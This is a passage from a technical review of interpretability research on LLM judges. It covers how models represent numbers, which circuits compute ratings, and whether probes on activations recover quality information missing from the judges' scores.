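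The gap is so large because the linear formula makes the distance from 100 to 1,000 a hundred times the distance from 1 to 10, while the logarithmic formula makes the two distances equal. Cacioli's measures can't distinguish a true logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten in a similar way.

A successful linear probe is poor evidence that a model spaces numbers evenly, because a probe can also succeed on such a curve. Short stretches of the curve are almost straight. On a logarithmic scale, the steps between whole numbers shrink by only 2% from 500 to 510, compared with 85% from 1 to 10. The probe also doesn't have to follow the curve's overall shape, since it can combine any of the thousands of entries in the vector. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 entries to fit 26 numbers, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer.

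Cacioli suggests that the compression comes from the training text, where small numbers are much more common than large ones. A model with limited capacity does best if it represents common values more finely than rare ones. A count of six million whole numbers in web pages supports the claim about frequency, but the study did not train models on text with different number frequencies, so the explanation remains untested.

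The clean line may also depend partly on using controlled prompts rather than ordinary text. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined numbers in ordinary web text, labelling each by its order of magnitude. In three models, the average activations for these labels did not form a coherent line. In the two Gemma models, none of the most responsive sparse autoencoder features rose or fell steadily with magnitude. Linear probes still explained 54 to 69% of the variation in order of magnitude on test data.

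### Good geometry, poor comparisons

A model can represent magnitudes in order and still compare them poorly. When Cacioli asked which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama was right 79% of the time and Mistral 75%. Both were near chance (50%) on durations and physical distances, although the logarithmic geometry was just as clear. The duration and distance questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes. Cacioli planned a single-unit version but did not run it.

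Mistral also scored 50% on plain comparisons, such as 47 with 83, always favouring one answer position. Cacioli interprets this as a failure to use the number line when answering. But both models scored above 97% on another set of digit comparisons in the same study, so Mistral's failure may be specific to the prompt.

Cacioli's interventions also showed that the layer with the strongest logarithmic pattern is not necessarily the one where that pattern most affects the model's answer. Cacioli pushed activations along a direction that predicts the logarithm of a number and measured the change in the answer. At Llama's layer 5, where the pattern was modest, this had 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction, though it changed the answer's probability by only about three percentage points. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it had 1.2 times the effect of a random push.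 The difference was smaller in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3.

One possible explanation is that the change came too late. In Hindupur and colleagues' experiment, the model had copied the first number elsewhere by the middle layers, so a later change to the original would have had little effect. The late layers might also use magnitude in a way that shifting activations along one direction doesn't alter. Either way, the layer with the clearest number line isn't necessarily the one where a model compares numbers.

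### Numbers the answer leaves out

Some models' activations can encode which of two numbers is larger even when the model answers incorrectly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50 to 70% of the time, but a linear probe on their activations identified the larger number 94 to 99% of the time.

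This comparison favours the probe, which trained on many such questions, while the models saw one example in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, the models answered 92% of questions correctly on average, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised this to 95%. The original gap therefore seems to come largely from how the models turned the information into an answer, and training can close most of it.

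Activations also contain information about a number that the model has yet to write. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue. This model writes one digit at a time, so a first digit of 7 could begin either 7 or 7,000. Before the model wrote any digits of its answer, probes on its activations predicted the answer's order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy. The probes also estimated the mean, median and spread of the answers the model gave over 100 attempts.

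These probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones, so they may have computed part of the forecast instead of reading a number the model had already computed. The result matters most for long rating scales, because on a scale from 1 to 5 the rating is usually a single token, and the model's probability for each rating is available without a probe.

### Short ordered scales

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9, which are closer to the grades judges use. In both Qwen2.5-Math and BERT, an older language model, numbers had more similar activations when they were closer together or their ratio was closer to 1. The evidence was less consistent for a compressed number line, on which 8 and 9 should be more alike than 1 and 2. BERT showed this pattern across tasks, while Qwen showed it for sentences about larger numbers but not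 for those about smaller ones. The models also represented numbers along largely separate directions for different tasks, although a linear transformation could usually map one task's layout onto another's. A judge may therefore use a different number line for a grade of 3 than for the number in a sentence about three apples, if it uses one for grades at all.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect even spacing on some ordered scales. It considers a model that learns an order only from comparisons between neighbours. The analysis assumes that the model gives each item a score along one direction, and that each score must exceed the previous one by at least γ. Regularisation, which penalises large vectors, then removes everything outside that direction and shrinks every gap to exactly γ. Singh also argues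 informally that the two end items can drift outwards because each has only one neighbour, and small models trained on this task did show stretched ends.

Singh also examined the digits 0 to 9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The most important direction mainly separated 0 from the other digits, and position along the second most important direction had a correlation of about 0.81 with the digits' order. The digits are therefore roughly in order along the second direction, but this result doesn't establish how they are spaced or whether the model uses this arrangement.

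Bassi and Tomar found that for two other short scales, table columns and bracket nesting depth, the average activations lay almost entirely along one direction. They suggest this happens when a model can work out the position from the token itself. They found that removing the main directions made the positions much harder for a probe to read, but did not test whether this changed the model's output.

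The result closest to grading is in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026). They showed five models several texts with scores, such as 61 or 78, and asked for a new text that would score higher. Linear probes at the score tokens explained 10 to 15% of the variation in scores in the early layers and 85 to 92% in the best late layer. However, the models were reading scores they had been given, rather than producing their own as a judge does.

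### Would grades inherit the spacing?

On a logarithmic line, the distance from 1 to 2 is ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69, and the distance from 4 to 5 is ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22, about a third as much. GPT-5's clock-drawing scores separated the worst drawings better than the best. Logarithmic spacing might explain this, but a nearly accurate drawing may also just be harder to tell from an accurate one.

None of these studies shows that logarithmic spacing applies to grades. Most of the evidence for it comes from ranges that reach 100, 1,000 or more. From 1 to 5, a straight line explains 95% of the variation in the numbers' logarithms, so linear and logarithmic spacing are hard to tell apart. A judge could also treat the five digits as labels, like letters, and choose between them without using their positions on a number line.

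Researchers could test this by pushing a judge's activations in small, equal steps along the direction that shifts its rating, and recording when the most likely rating changes. If the judge picks the nearest digit on a logarithmic line, the most likely rating should stay at 2 for about 2.2 times as many steps as it stays at 4. If the line is evenly spaced, it should stay at each for the same number of steps.

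The researchers would then repeat the test with the same five quality levels under different labels. With the numbers 11 to 15, logarithmic spacing predicts that 12 will last only 1.2 times as long as 14. With a reversed rubric, 2 should still last longer than 4, although 2 now describes a good response. With the letters A to E, there is no prediction from the number line. If the pattern follows the numbers after correction for the judge's number prior, the uneven spacing of the grades comes from how the judge represents numbers. If the pattern stays with the same quality levels whatever their labels, it comes from how the judge represents quality.

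## Where inside an LLM judge is the score computed?

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model forms one judgement in its middle and late layers, and that separate output branches then convert it into a digit or a word. On this view, a model can give conflicting answers in different formats because the conversion is fragile, even though the judgement is stable. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar, yes or no.

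The two answers would be consistent if the judge says "Yes" only to pairs it would rate 4 or 5. Both are too harsh, since people had rated the pair at least 4, but we can't tell from the outputs alone whether they came from the same judgement.

### Tracing a rating through the model

Feldhus and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) and Llama-3.1-8B. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how helpful a chatbot's response was, and how positive a Yelp review was.

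The researchers first paired texts that people had labelled in opposite ways, such as a five-star and a one-star review. They used the same prompt for both texts, which had the same number of tokens. They call these minimal pairs, but the two reviews could be about different restaurants and share hardly any words. Averaging over 100 to 500 pairs removes most incidental differences, though not those that tend to accompany quality.

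The quantity they traced was the expected score, which registers small changes that leave the most likely rating the same. They then looked for the connections, or edges, that account for the difference in expected score between the two texts. An edge runs from one component to another. The components are attention heads and MLPs; an MLP processes each token's vector separately. For Gemma-3-12B on the grammar task there are about 1.46 million candidate edges, too many to patch one by one, so the researchers estimated each effect:

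effect ≈ (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

S is the sending component's output on each of the two texts, clean and corrupted. ∇R is the gradient at the receiving component, which measures how much the expected score would change if that component's input changed slightly. For edges between tokens, the estimate also includes how strongly the head attends from one token to the other. Estimating every edge for a pair of texts takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. The strongest edges, usually the top 200, form the circuit.

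The researchers also found a circuit for a classification prompt, which asked for a label such as "Yes" or "No" instead of a rating. The proposed evaluator is the part that the two circuits share, and the formatters are the parts found in only one of them. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits together contained 17 attention heads, of which three were in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the classification circuit.

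The depth of these components only partly fits the theory. The rating and classification circuits for sentence similarity overlap more in the middle layers than at the end. But the three shared heads for grammar are in the last three of Gemma-3-12B's 48 layers, while the formatter heads start at layer 6. Four of the nine rating-only heads for grammar also act mainly as shared heads for similarity. "Evaluator" and "formatter" therefore describe a component's role in one task rather than a fixed stage of processing.

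Some sharing is also unavoidable. These models process text from left to right, and in four of the five tasks the text comes before the question, so their activations over the text are the same whichever question follows. Much of the evaluator consists of MLPs that act on the text, and only the components that act later can show whether the judgement is independent of the format.

### How much the circuit explains

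To test a circuit, Feldhus and colleagues ran the model on the corrupted text, restored the circuit's edges to their values from the clean run, and measured how much of the gap in expected score this closed. For example, if the clean text had an expected score of 4.5 and the corrupted text 1.5, and restoring the edges raised the corrupted text's score to 4.2, the circuit would recover 90% of the gap.

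In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap for the median pair. Random edges recovered almost nothing. In the other four combinations, recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and reviews, rose more slowly for Llama on entailment, and peaked at about 40% for Llama on reviews.

This shows that the edges are enough to carry the rating, but not that they compute it, because an edge close to the output can pass on a result from earlier layers. Five edges were enough for helpfulness in Gemma-3-27B, and the researchers report that such edges lie deep in the network.

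A traced circuit is not the only possible one. Circuits traced on two halves of the same data shared 22 to 78% of their top 100 edges, depending on the model and task. A different search method, which tests edges by patching them, found circuits that shared only 2 to 3% of their edges with the originals, although this comparison used ten pairs. Scoring edges separately can also miss components that matter mainly in combination. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching two sites together with patching them one at a time, in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 runs, the predicted interaction between the sites was more than ten times as visible when both were patched together.

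Feldhus and colleagues next tested whether the evaluator is specific to judging. They set its components' outputs to zero and asked the models factual questions, then repeated the test with the same number of random components. In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator generally lowered accuracy less than removing random components. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator and to 20% without the random components. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on the same questions fell from 79% to 18% without the evaluator and to 56% without the random components.

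Random removal is a weak baseline because it could include early layers that all later processing depends on. A fall of 30 points is still a large loss for an ability that supposedly depends on other parts of the model. The random comparison also covers only the factual questions. The evidence that judging collapses comes from another test, in which the researchers replaced the circuit's edges, starting with the most important ones, with values from the corrupted run. These results suggest that some models use partly different components to judge and to recall facts, but they don't isolate a module for judging.

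### Steering the rating

If the judgement is a single quantity, shifting the activations along one direction should raise or lower the rating. At each evaluator component, Feldhus and colleagues computed the average difference between activations for high-rated and low-rated texts. They then added twice this difference to the activations while the model rated texts from another task. Adding the difference from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5-7B's average expected score on entailment from 2.75 to 4.94, Llama's from 3.32 to 4.98 and Gemma-3-12B's from 3.27 to 4.21. In Gemma-3-12B, they also tried adding random vectors of the same size, which lowered the ratings in all 20 runs.

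The researchers also trained a direction inside a single attention head of Gemma-3-12B so that copying the value along it from the clean run would reproduce that run's rating. Pushing along this direction moved the rating on the lake sentences from 3 to 4. When they tried such directions on a task they weren't trained on, the average expected score fell by 0.42 points in one case and 0.49 in the other. Random rotations shifted it by less than 0.01.

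A single direction can therefore change the rating, but it may represent the choice of digit rather than quality. The difference between the activations for high-rated and low-rated texts includes this choice, because the model writes higher digits for the high-rated texts. A direction for "write a high digit" would also transfer from grammar to entailment, because both tasks use a scale from 1 to 5. A reversed rubric, in which 1 means excellent, could separate the two explanations. Pushing along a quality direction should then move the rating towards 1, while pushing along a digit direction should still move it towards 5.

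The trained dimension's values also followed human labels fairly closely, although the training used only the model's own ratings. But the ordinary expected score followed the labels more closely in 13 of 15 comparisons across the five models, so for most purposes there is little to gain from reading the trained dimension instead.

### Moving a judgement between formats

The transfer experiment tests the theory more directly. Feldhus and colleagues gave a model a rating prompt containing a text that it scored above 4, and recorded the evaluator's activations. They then gave it a classification prompt containing a text that received a negative label, and replaced the evaluator's activations with the recorded ones. If both formats use the same judgement, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on the entailment task. The table shows how often it did. An asterisk marks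 results from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Helpfulness | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 41% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 22%* | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 8%* | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 5%* | 1% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer worked almost every time on four tasks. The injected activations never made the model write a "5", so the classification branch had converted them into its own vocabulary. But in 11 of the 24 combinations, fewer than 10% of the answers changed.

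Even the successes have more than one possible explanation. All the injected activations came from highly rated texts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that activations from any rating prompt would push the model towards "Yes". The evaluator also includes early MLPs that encode the input, so overwriting them may partly replace the bad text with the good one, which the model could then judge from scratch.

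Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. They argue that when several labels compete, the injected signal can raise all of them without putting the positive one first. They examined this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations to show which tokens those activations make more likely. In Gemma-3-27B, the late components for entailment spread their probability over three labels, and the strongest was only 2.7 times as likely as the weakest. For similarity, the ratio was 19. The researchers also suggest that formatters become more selective on open-ended tasks as models grow.

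The table only partly supports these explanations. The transfer nearly always worked on entailment in Qwen2.5-7B, even though that task has three labels, and it failed on several two-label tasks, such as grammar in Gemma-3-27B and similarity in Qwen2.5-14B. On helpfulness and reviews, the transfer changed fewer answers in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. The Gemma models show no such trend because the transfer changed almost no answers in either.

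Failed transfers also cast doubt on the idea that the evaluator supplies the same signal in both formats. When a classification prompt contains the good text, the model normally answers "Yes", so its formatter can already convert the evaluator's signal for that text. If the rating prompt produced the same signal, injecting it into a classification prompt with the bad text should usually produce "Yes" too. A failed transfer therefore suggests that either the evaluator's activations differ between the formats or components outside the evaluator still carry the verdict on the bad text. The second explanation is plausible for larger models, which seem to send a judgement through several redundant pathways.

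Another steering experiment points to the first explanation, that the code is specific to the format. The researchers took a direction from yes/no verdicts on similarity and added it while each model rated similarity from 1 to 5. If the two formats shared a code, the ratings should have risen. Instead, they fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.40 to 2.74 in Gemma-3-12B, barely changed in the two largest models, and rose from 3.04 to 3.47 in Llama.

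Feldhus and colleagues interpret this as more evidence for the formatters' role, because a direction cannot turn a category into a rating. But the model was already producing ratings, so a shared signal would only have needed to be stronger. When discussing a control for this experiment, they conclude that "the failure reflects a missing steerable direction", which fits a format-specific code better than a shared signal.

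They also ran the transfer in reverse, from a confident "Yes" to a rating prompt for a text rated below 4. The expected score rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but usually by very little. The rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs, except for Llama on helpfulness (58%) and Gemma-3-12B on similarity (38%). The average expected score stayed below 2 in 17 of the 24 combinations, whereas probability spread evenly over 1 to 5 would give 3. This doesn't fit the researchers' prediction that the signal would spread over the five ratings without settling on one. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the forward transfer worked well, the average rose only from 1.59 to 1.78 for similarity and fell from 2.29 to 1.65 for grammar.

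Some of the researchers' checks support a shared judgement. Using the logit lens, they found that the rating and classification circuits pointed to similar words, such as "identical" and "perfectly", between about 50% and 85% of the way through the network, though they acknowledge that this is a correlation. In the same part of Gemma-3-12B, most of the strongest MLP features on the grammar task indicated that the next token would be a number, whatever the rating, so information about the format is present well before the last layers.

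The evidence that a judgement can transfer between formats is strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, and even there it is mainly in one direction. In the other models, the way the judgement is encoded probably depends at least partly on the format. For the model and task in the lake example, the transfer changed half of the verdicts, so the conflicting answers could have arisen at either stage.

Other work supports the broader idea that models form a judgement before they express it. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) finds that when a judgement is disrupted, the disruption enters late in the network, after the judgement can already be read from the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that rate their confidence in their own answers. It finds that the information behind the rating appears while the model is writing its answer,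 and that the model retrieves it later. Rating its own answer is a different task from grading another text, but the result shows that a model can prepare a numeric judgement before it is asked for one.

### Where two trained judges form a rating

The closest independent study, *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026), examined two models fine-tuned as judges, Themis and Prometheus. Its pairs of summaries were much closer to minimal. GPT-4o inserted exactly one error into a news summary, such as a wrong name or tense, and recorded which tokens it had changed. Vasava and Jiang then patched activations from the correct summary into a run on the faulty one.

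Themis, which has 32 layers, computed the rating in a clear order. MLPs in the first few layers registered the changed word. Attention in layers 13 to 15 moved information about the error to the final token, and MLPs from about layer 17 onwards turned it into a rating. The logit lens gave all five ratings almost no probability until about layer 22, and the eventual rating emerged sharply around layer 26. In Prometheus it emerged around layer 25. Neither depth changed on a second set of news summaries.

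The rating becomes readable as a digit at these depths, but information about quality could be present in earlier layers in a form that the output layer cannot decode. Vasava and Jiang also kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, so their results do not show how a judge processes errors that leave its rating unchanged.

Themis was fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, which already had most of this process. In Llama-3-8B, the rating emerged two layers later than in Themis, and early MLPs had more influence at the final token. Fine-tuning seems to have separated and sped up the existing process. Like the circuits of Feldhus and colleagues, this process has an early stage that evaluates the text and a late one that writes the rating. But Vasava and Jiang used only ratings from 1 to 5, so their results don't show whether the model would use the same early stage for another rating format.

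### Essay quality across the layers

Studies of essay scoring look for information about essay quality in each layer, mostly with linear probes trained on human scores. *From Texts to Scores* (Zuo, You and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models on two sets of English essays and one of Portuguese essays. Information about quality emerged gradually across the layers and partly carried over to essays on other topics. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. The paper also found individual neurons whose activity tracked the essay scores and whose behaviour was sensitive to intervention. For longer essays, more of these neurons were in deeper layers.

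The information may fade again before the output. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, trained probes on 25 models without assistant training, using 75 English exam responses. The probes usually worked best before the last layer. At the last layer, the median explained variation was 34% lower than at its peak. Unlike the result for neurons, the probes' average accuracy across models peaked latest for the shortest of the three exam tasks. But that task had only 21 responses, and its signal was clearly above chance in only 9 of the 25 models.

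Huang and colleagues also tested whether different criteria affect the score separately. They made good essays worse on one criterion, such as grammar, and used the change in activations to find a direction for that criterion. For the longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct. They then steered the models along these directions while the models scored the damaged essays. When an essay had poor grammar, the grammar direction raised its expected score barely more than the vocabulary direction did. Across all the tests, the direction that matched the damaged criterion raised the score by 0.007 points more than the directions that didn't, a difference of less than 2% of the average effect.

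Most of the effect came from the component that all the criterion directions shared. When Huang and colleagues removed it, steering no longer raised the score. When they removed only the overlap between two criteria, what remained of each direction still raised the score, perhaps because it kept some of the shared component. The shared component resembles the single direction that Feldhus and colleagues propose, but it does not necessarily represent quality. A direction learned from human scores moved the models' ratings less than the criterion directions did, and the direction for spelling and punctuation moved them most.

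A model with a shared direction that can move its ratings may still assess several qualities separately earlier in the network and combine them only when it produces the score. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads and found that the directions for essay quality differed between traits and between essay topics. For some traits, heads in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B distinguished good essays from bad ones better than heads in the early or upper-middle layers. The results from the five models of Feldhus and colleagues and the 25 of Huang and colleagues support the existence of a shared direction that can move a rating, but they do not show that the judgement has only one dimension.

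## Do a judge's activations hold more about quality than its score reports?

A judge computes its score from its activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information as the score. Researchers need to test whether any extra information concerns quality, and whether a simple method can read it. They have compared several read-outs, which are ways to get a score from an unmodified judge. Some use only what the model already provides, while others train a probe on human ratings. Trained probes usually agree better with people, but their success is harder to interpret.

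### Read-outs that need no labels

The expected score uses only the probabilities from the last layer. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, extend it to every layer with a method called LAGER. They apply the logit lens at each depth and keep the raw values for the rating tokens. If zᵢ(s) is the value that layer i gives to rating s, then

z(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(s)

The expected score is then calculated from these combined values in the usual way. A weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others gives the ordinary expected score. Lai and colleagues either weight every layer equally, which requires no labels, or fit the weights once per model on a small set of human ratings.

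The test covered six models and three sets of responses that people had rated from 1 to 5. When the judges gave a rating without reasoning first, the fitted weights raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.48 to 0.57 for Llama 3.3 70B. Mistral Small 24B gained only about 0.01. Equal weights did almost as well as fitted ones for both Llama models, but they lowered InternLM3 8B's correlation from 0.48 to 0.42. When the judges reasoned first, the gains were smaller for most models.

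In the two models that Lai and colleagues examined layer by layer, scores from roughly layers 20 to 30 agreed best with human ratings, and agreement fell at the last layer. They suggest that the last layer loses fine distinctions because it is used to pick the next token. Averaging over layers may also help by making overconfident probabilities less extreme, which would improve the expected score without adding information about quality.

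For pairwise judging, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, read a preference from a pair of contrasting statements. After showing the model two summaries, they complete the prompt once with "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They record the activations φ₁ and φ₂ at the final token and compute

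d = (φ₁ − μ₁) − (φ₂ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages over all pairs in the dataset. Subtracting the averages removes the constant difference between writing "1" and writing "2". Maiya and colleagues expect that the largest remaining difference is whether the statement fits the model's own view of the two summaries. They therefore take the direction along which d varies most, its first principal component, and use the position along it as the preference. This requires no labels, except that a principal component has no sign, so something must settle which end means "Choice 1 is better".

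The baseline was the model's stated choice, averaged over both orders of the answers. Across six datasets on text quality and common sense, the unsupervised probe matched the reference answers better than this baseline in all but one test, which used the smallest model. The probe also transferred well between datasets. For Llama 3.1 70B, a direction found on any of the other five datasets had an F1 score of 0.76 on pairs of news summaries (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect).

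### Training probes on preferences

With labels, Maiya and colleagues replace the principal component with learned weights w:

P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w·d)

Trained on 5,000 examples, this supervised probe did better than the unsupervised one on new examples from the same dataset. It also beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples. But it transferred less well to other datasets. On the news summaries, supervised probes trained on other datasets scored between 0.58 and 0.77. The unsupervised directions from different datasets were mostly similar, apart from their sign, while the supervised ones were nearly unrelated. Training with labels seems to have made each probe rely on something specific to its dataset.

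Girrbach and colleagues trained linear probes, w·h + b, to score single responses, where h is the judge's activation at the position where it would write its rating. Averaged over ten sets of comparisons, the probe for Qwen3 14B picked the preferred response 78% of the time, compared with 64% for the expected score and 74% for an ordinary ten-point rating. For Phi-4, whose output probabilities were better calibrated, the probe and the expected score both reached about 80%.

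The probe therefore helped most where the output probabilities were poor, but even there it was not the only remedy, since the probability of "yes" also gave 78% for Qwen3 14B without any training. The probes were worse at grading. Phi-4's probe had an average correlation of about 0.47 with human and GPT-4 ratings, against 0.59 for its ordinary ten-point ratings. Girrbach and colleagues think this is because the training objective rewards separating good responses from bad ones and pushes scores towards the extremes.

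Probing may also make smaller judges useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, find that the hidden states of small language models hold a lot of information about quality, even though the models write poorly. They propose that evaluating a text takes much less capacity than generating one, and they predict ratings for separate aspects of quality from a small model's intermediate layers. They aim to replace an expensive judge, so they leave open whether a large judge's own score omits information.

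### Features that track summary quality

Haldar and colleagues studied this question directly, using Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models with about 27 billion parameters as judges. The models scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts had rated the same summaries, and the researchers used the median of their ratings. They recorded each judge's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gave its score, and converted them to sparse autoencoder features. The main results come from layer 53, close to the end of both models.

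To find features that track quality, they called a summary good if its median rating was 4 or 5 and bad if it was 3 or lower. For each feature, they compared p, the share of good summaries among those that activated it, with π, the share of good summaries overall:

h = 2(arcsin √p − arcsin √π)

They kept a feature if h was above 0.2 or below −0.2 and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Suppose 70% of all summaries are good, but only 55% of those that activate a feature are. Then h is −0.31, and the feature counts as a sign of a bad summary if the difference is also significant.

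For Gemma, 87 features passed for consistency, 79 for relevance, 74 for coherence and 42 for fluency. The dictionary has 16,384 features, but only 132 to 152 per criterion ever activated at this token, because a sparse autoencoder keeps most features off by design and every prompt for a criterion ends with the same text. Between a third and three-fifths of the features that could have passed did. When Haldar and colleagues shuffled the expert ratings among the summaries, only 2 to 5 passed on average.

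More of the selected features marked bad summaries than good ones in seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. For consistency in Gemma, the split was 66 to 21. The judges may mainly detect flaws, but the formula also favours flaw features when most summaries are good. On fluency, 91% were good, so a feature that activated only on good summaries could reach an h of just 0.62, while one that activated only on bad summaries could reach −2.52. On coherence, where the two groups were nearly equal, the split was close to even in Gemma and favoured features that marked good summaries in Qwen. Relevance is the only criterion on which both judges had more flaw features than the imbalance would explain. Its definition includes an instruction to penalise redundant content, which may account for the excess.

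Haldar and colleagues then trained probes on the selected features to predict the expert ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The table shows the results for Gemma on 320 held-out summaries. The refitted output is a model trained on the same expert ratings, but using only the judge's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. The last column shows each expert's agreement with the median of the other two, averaged over the three experts, on all 1,600 summaries.

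| Criterion | Reported score | Refitted output | Probe on selected features | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 | 0.416 |

The rise on fluency, from −0.419 to 0.558, is the largest, but about four-fifths of it also appears in the refitted output, so most of the problem was how the judge used the scale. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched the experts on only 13%. Its unrounded expected scores still put the summaries in roughly the right order more often than not. The prompt may have made Gemma harsher than the experts, because it asked for no capitalisation errors and the summaries were all in lower case, which the experts seem to have overlooked.

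The coherence results are better evidence that the activations contain information about quality that the score leaves out. Refitting the output hardly changed the agreement on coherence, so the probe's gain of about 0.17 can't come from a better use of the scale. The gain on relevance was small enough to be due to chance.

Gemma's reported score beat the probe on only one criterion, consistency, by 0.639 to 0.557. The activations probably contained the information, since the model computes its score from them. Refitting the judge's own probabilities lowered agreement by even more, which suggests that the fitting caused the probe's lower result. Only about a tenth of the training summaries were inconsistent, so the probe had few examples of inconsistency to learn from.

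The selected features do not look like concepts of quality. Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions, covers 113 of the 140 distinct features that Haldar and colleagues selected in Gemma. A small language model wrote each description from the texts that most activated the feature. Thirty-six descriptions concern numbers, 21 concern code, and only a few mention things such as coherent text or mistakes. Some features may represent the rating the judge is about to write rather than the assessment behind it. The descriptions are also based on general web text, and a feature may respond to different things in a grading prompt.

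Training on the whole activation vector gave almost the same agreement as training on the selected features. A few dozen of the sparse autoencoder's features were therefore enough to recover the information, but the autoencoder wasn't needed.

### When the verdict is worse than chance

The gap between activations and output is much larger on LLMBar, a set of paired answers. In its adversarial part, the worse answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more polished. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on it, running each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The verdicts agreed with the human label 45.6% of the time, while a probe on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

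A rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs, so the probe could have learned little more than a preference for short answers. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and retrained the probe. It still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels, so it kept about half of its original advantage over shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the judge's verdict scored 48.2%.

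These controls may miss surface features that nobody measured, and they may also remove real information about quality, since an answer can be better because it is short. But they make it unlikely that length alone explains the gap.

The gap was much smaller on most of the other benchmarks. The table shows the 50 judges' average accuracy, in percent, alongside that of a simple classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

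| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

Mukherjee and Sitaram call the length-only accuracy the surface-confound score and use it to predict when a probe is worth training. Across the eight benchmarks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how much a simpler probe, which sees one number per layer, improved on the verdict from a single order. They suggest using a probe when the score is above about 0.75 and otherwise just averaging the two orders.

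The rule may be useful, but it is weak evidence about what judges represent. When length predicts the label, a probe can also learn to use length, so its gain should rise with the score even if the activations contain nothing else of interest. On RewardBench 2, removing the surface features left a probe only about nine percentage points above its shuffled-label control.

The JudgeBench results also conflict with those of Girrbach and colleagues, whose probes scored 79 to 90% on that benchmark. They trained the probes on other data, which would normally make a probe worse than one trained on JudgeBench itself. They also used different judges and scored each response separately, but neither difference clearly explains such a large gap.

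### Grading single answers

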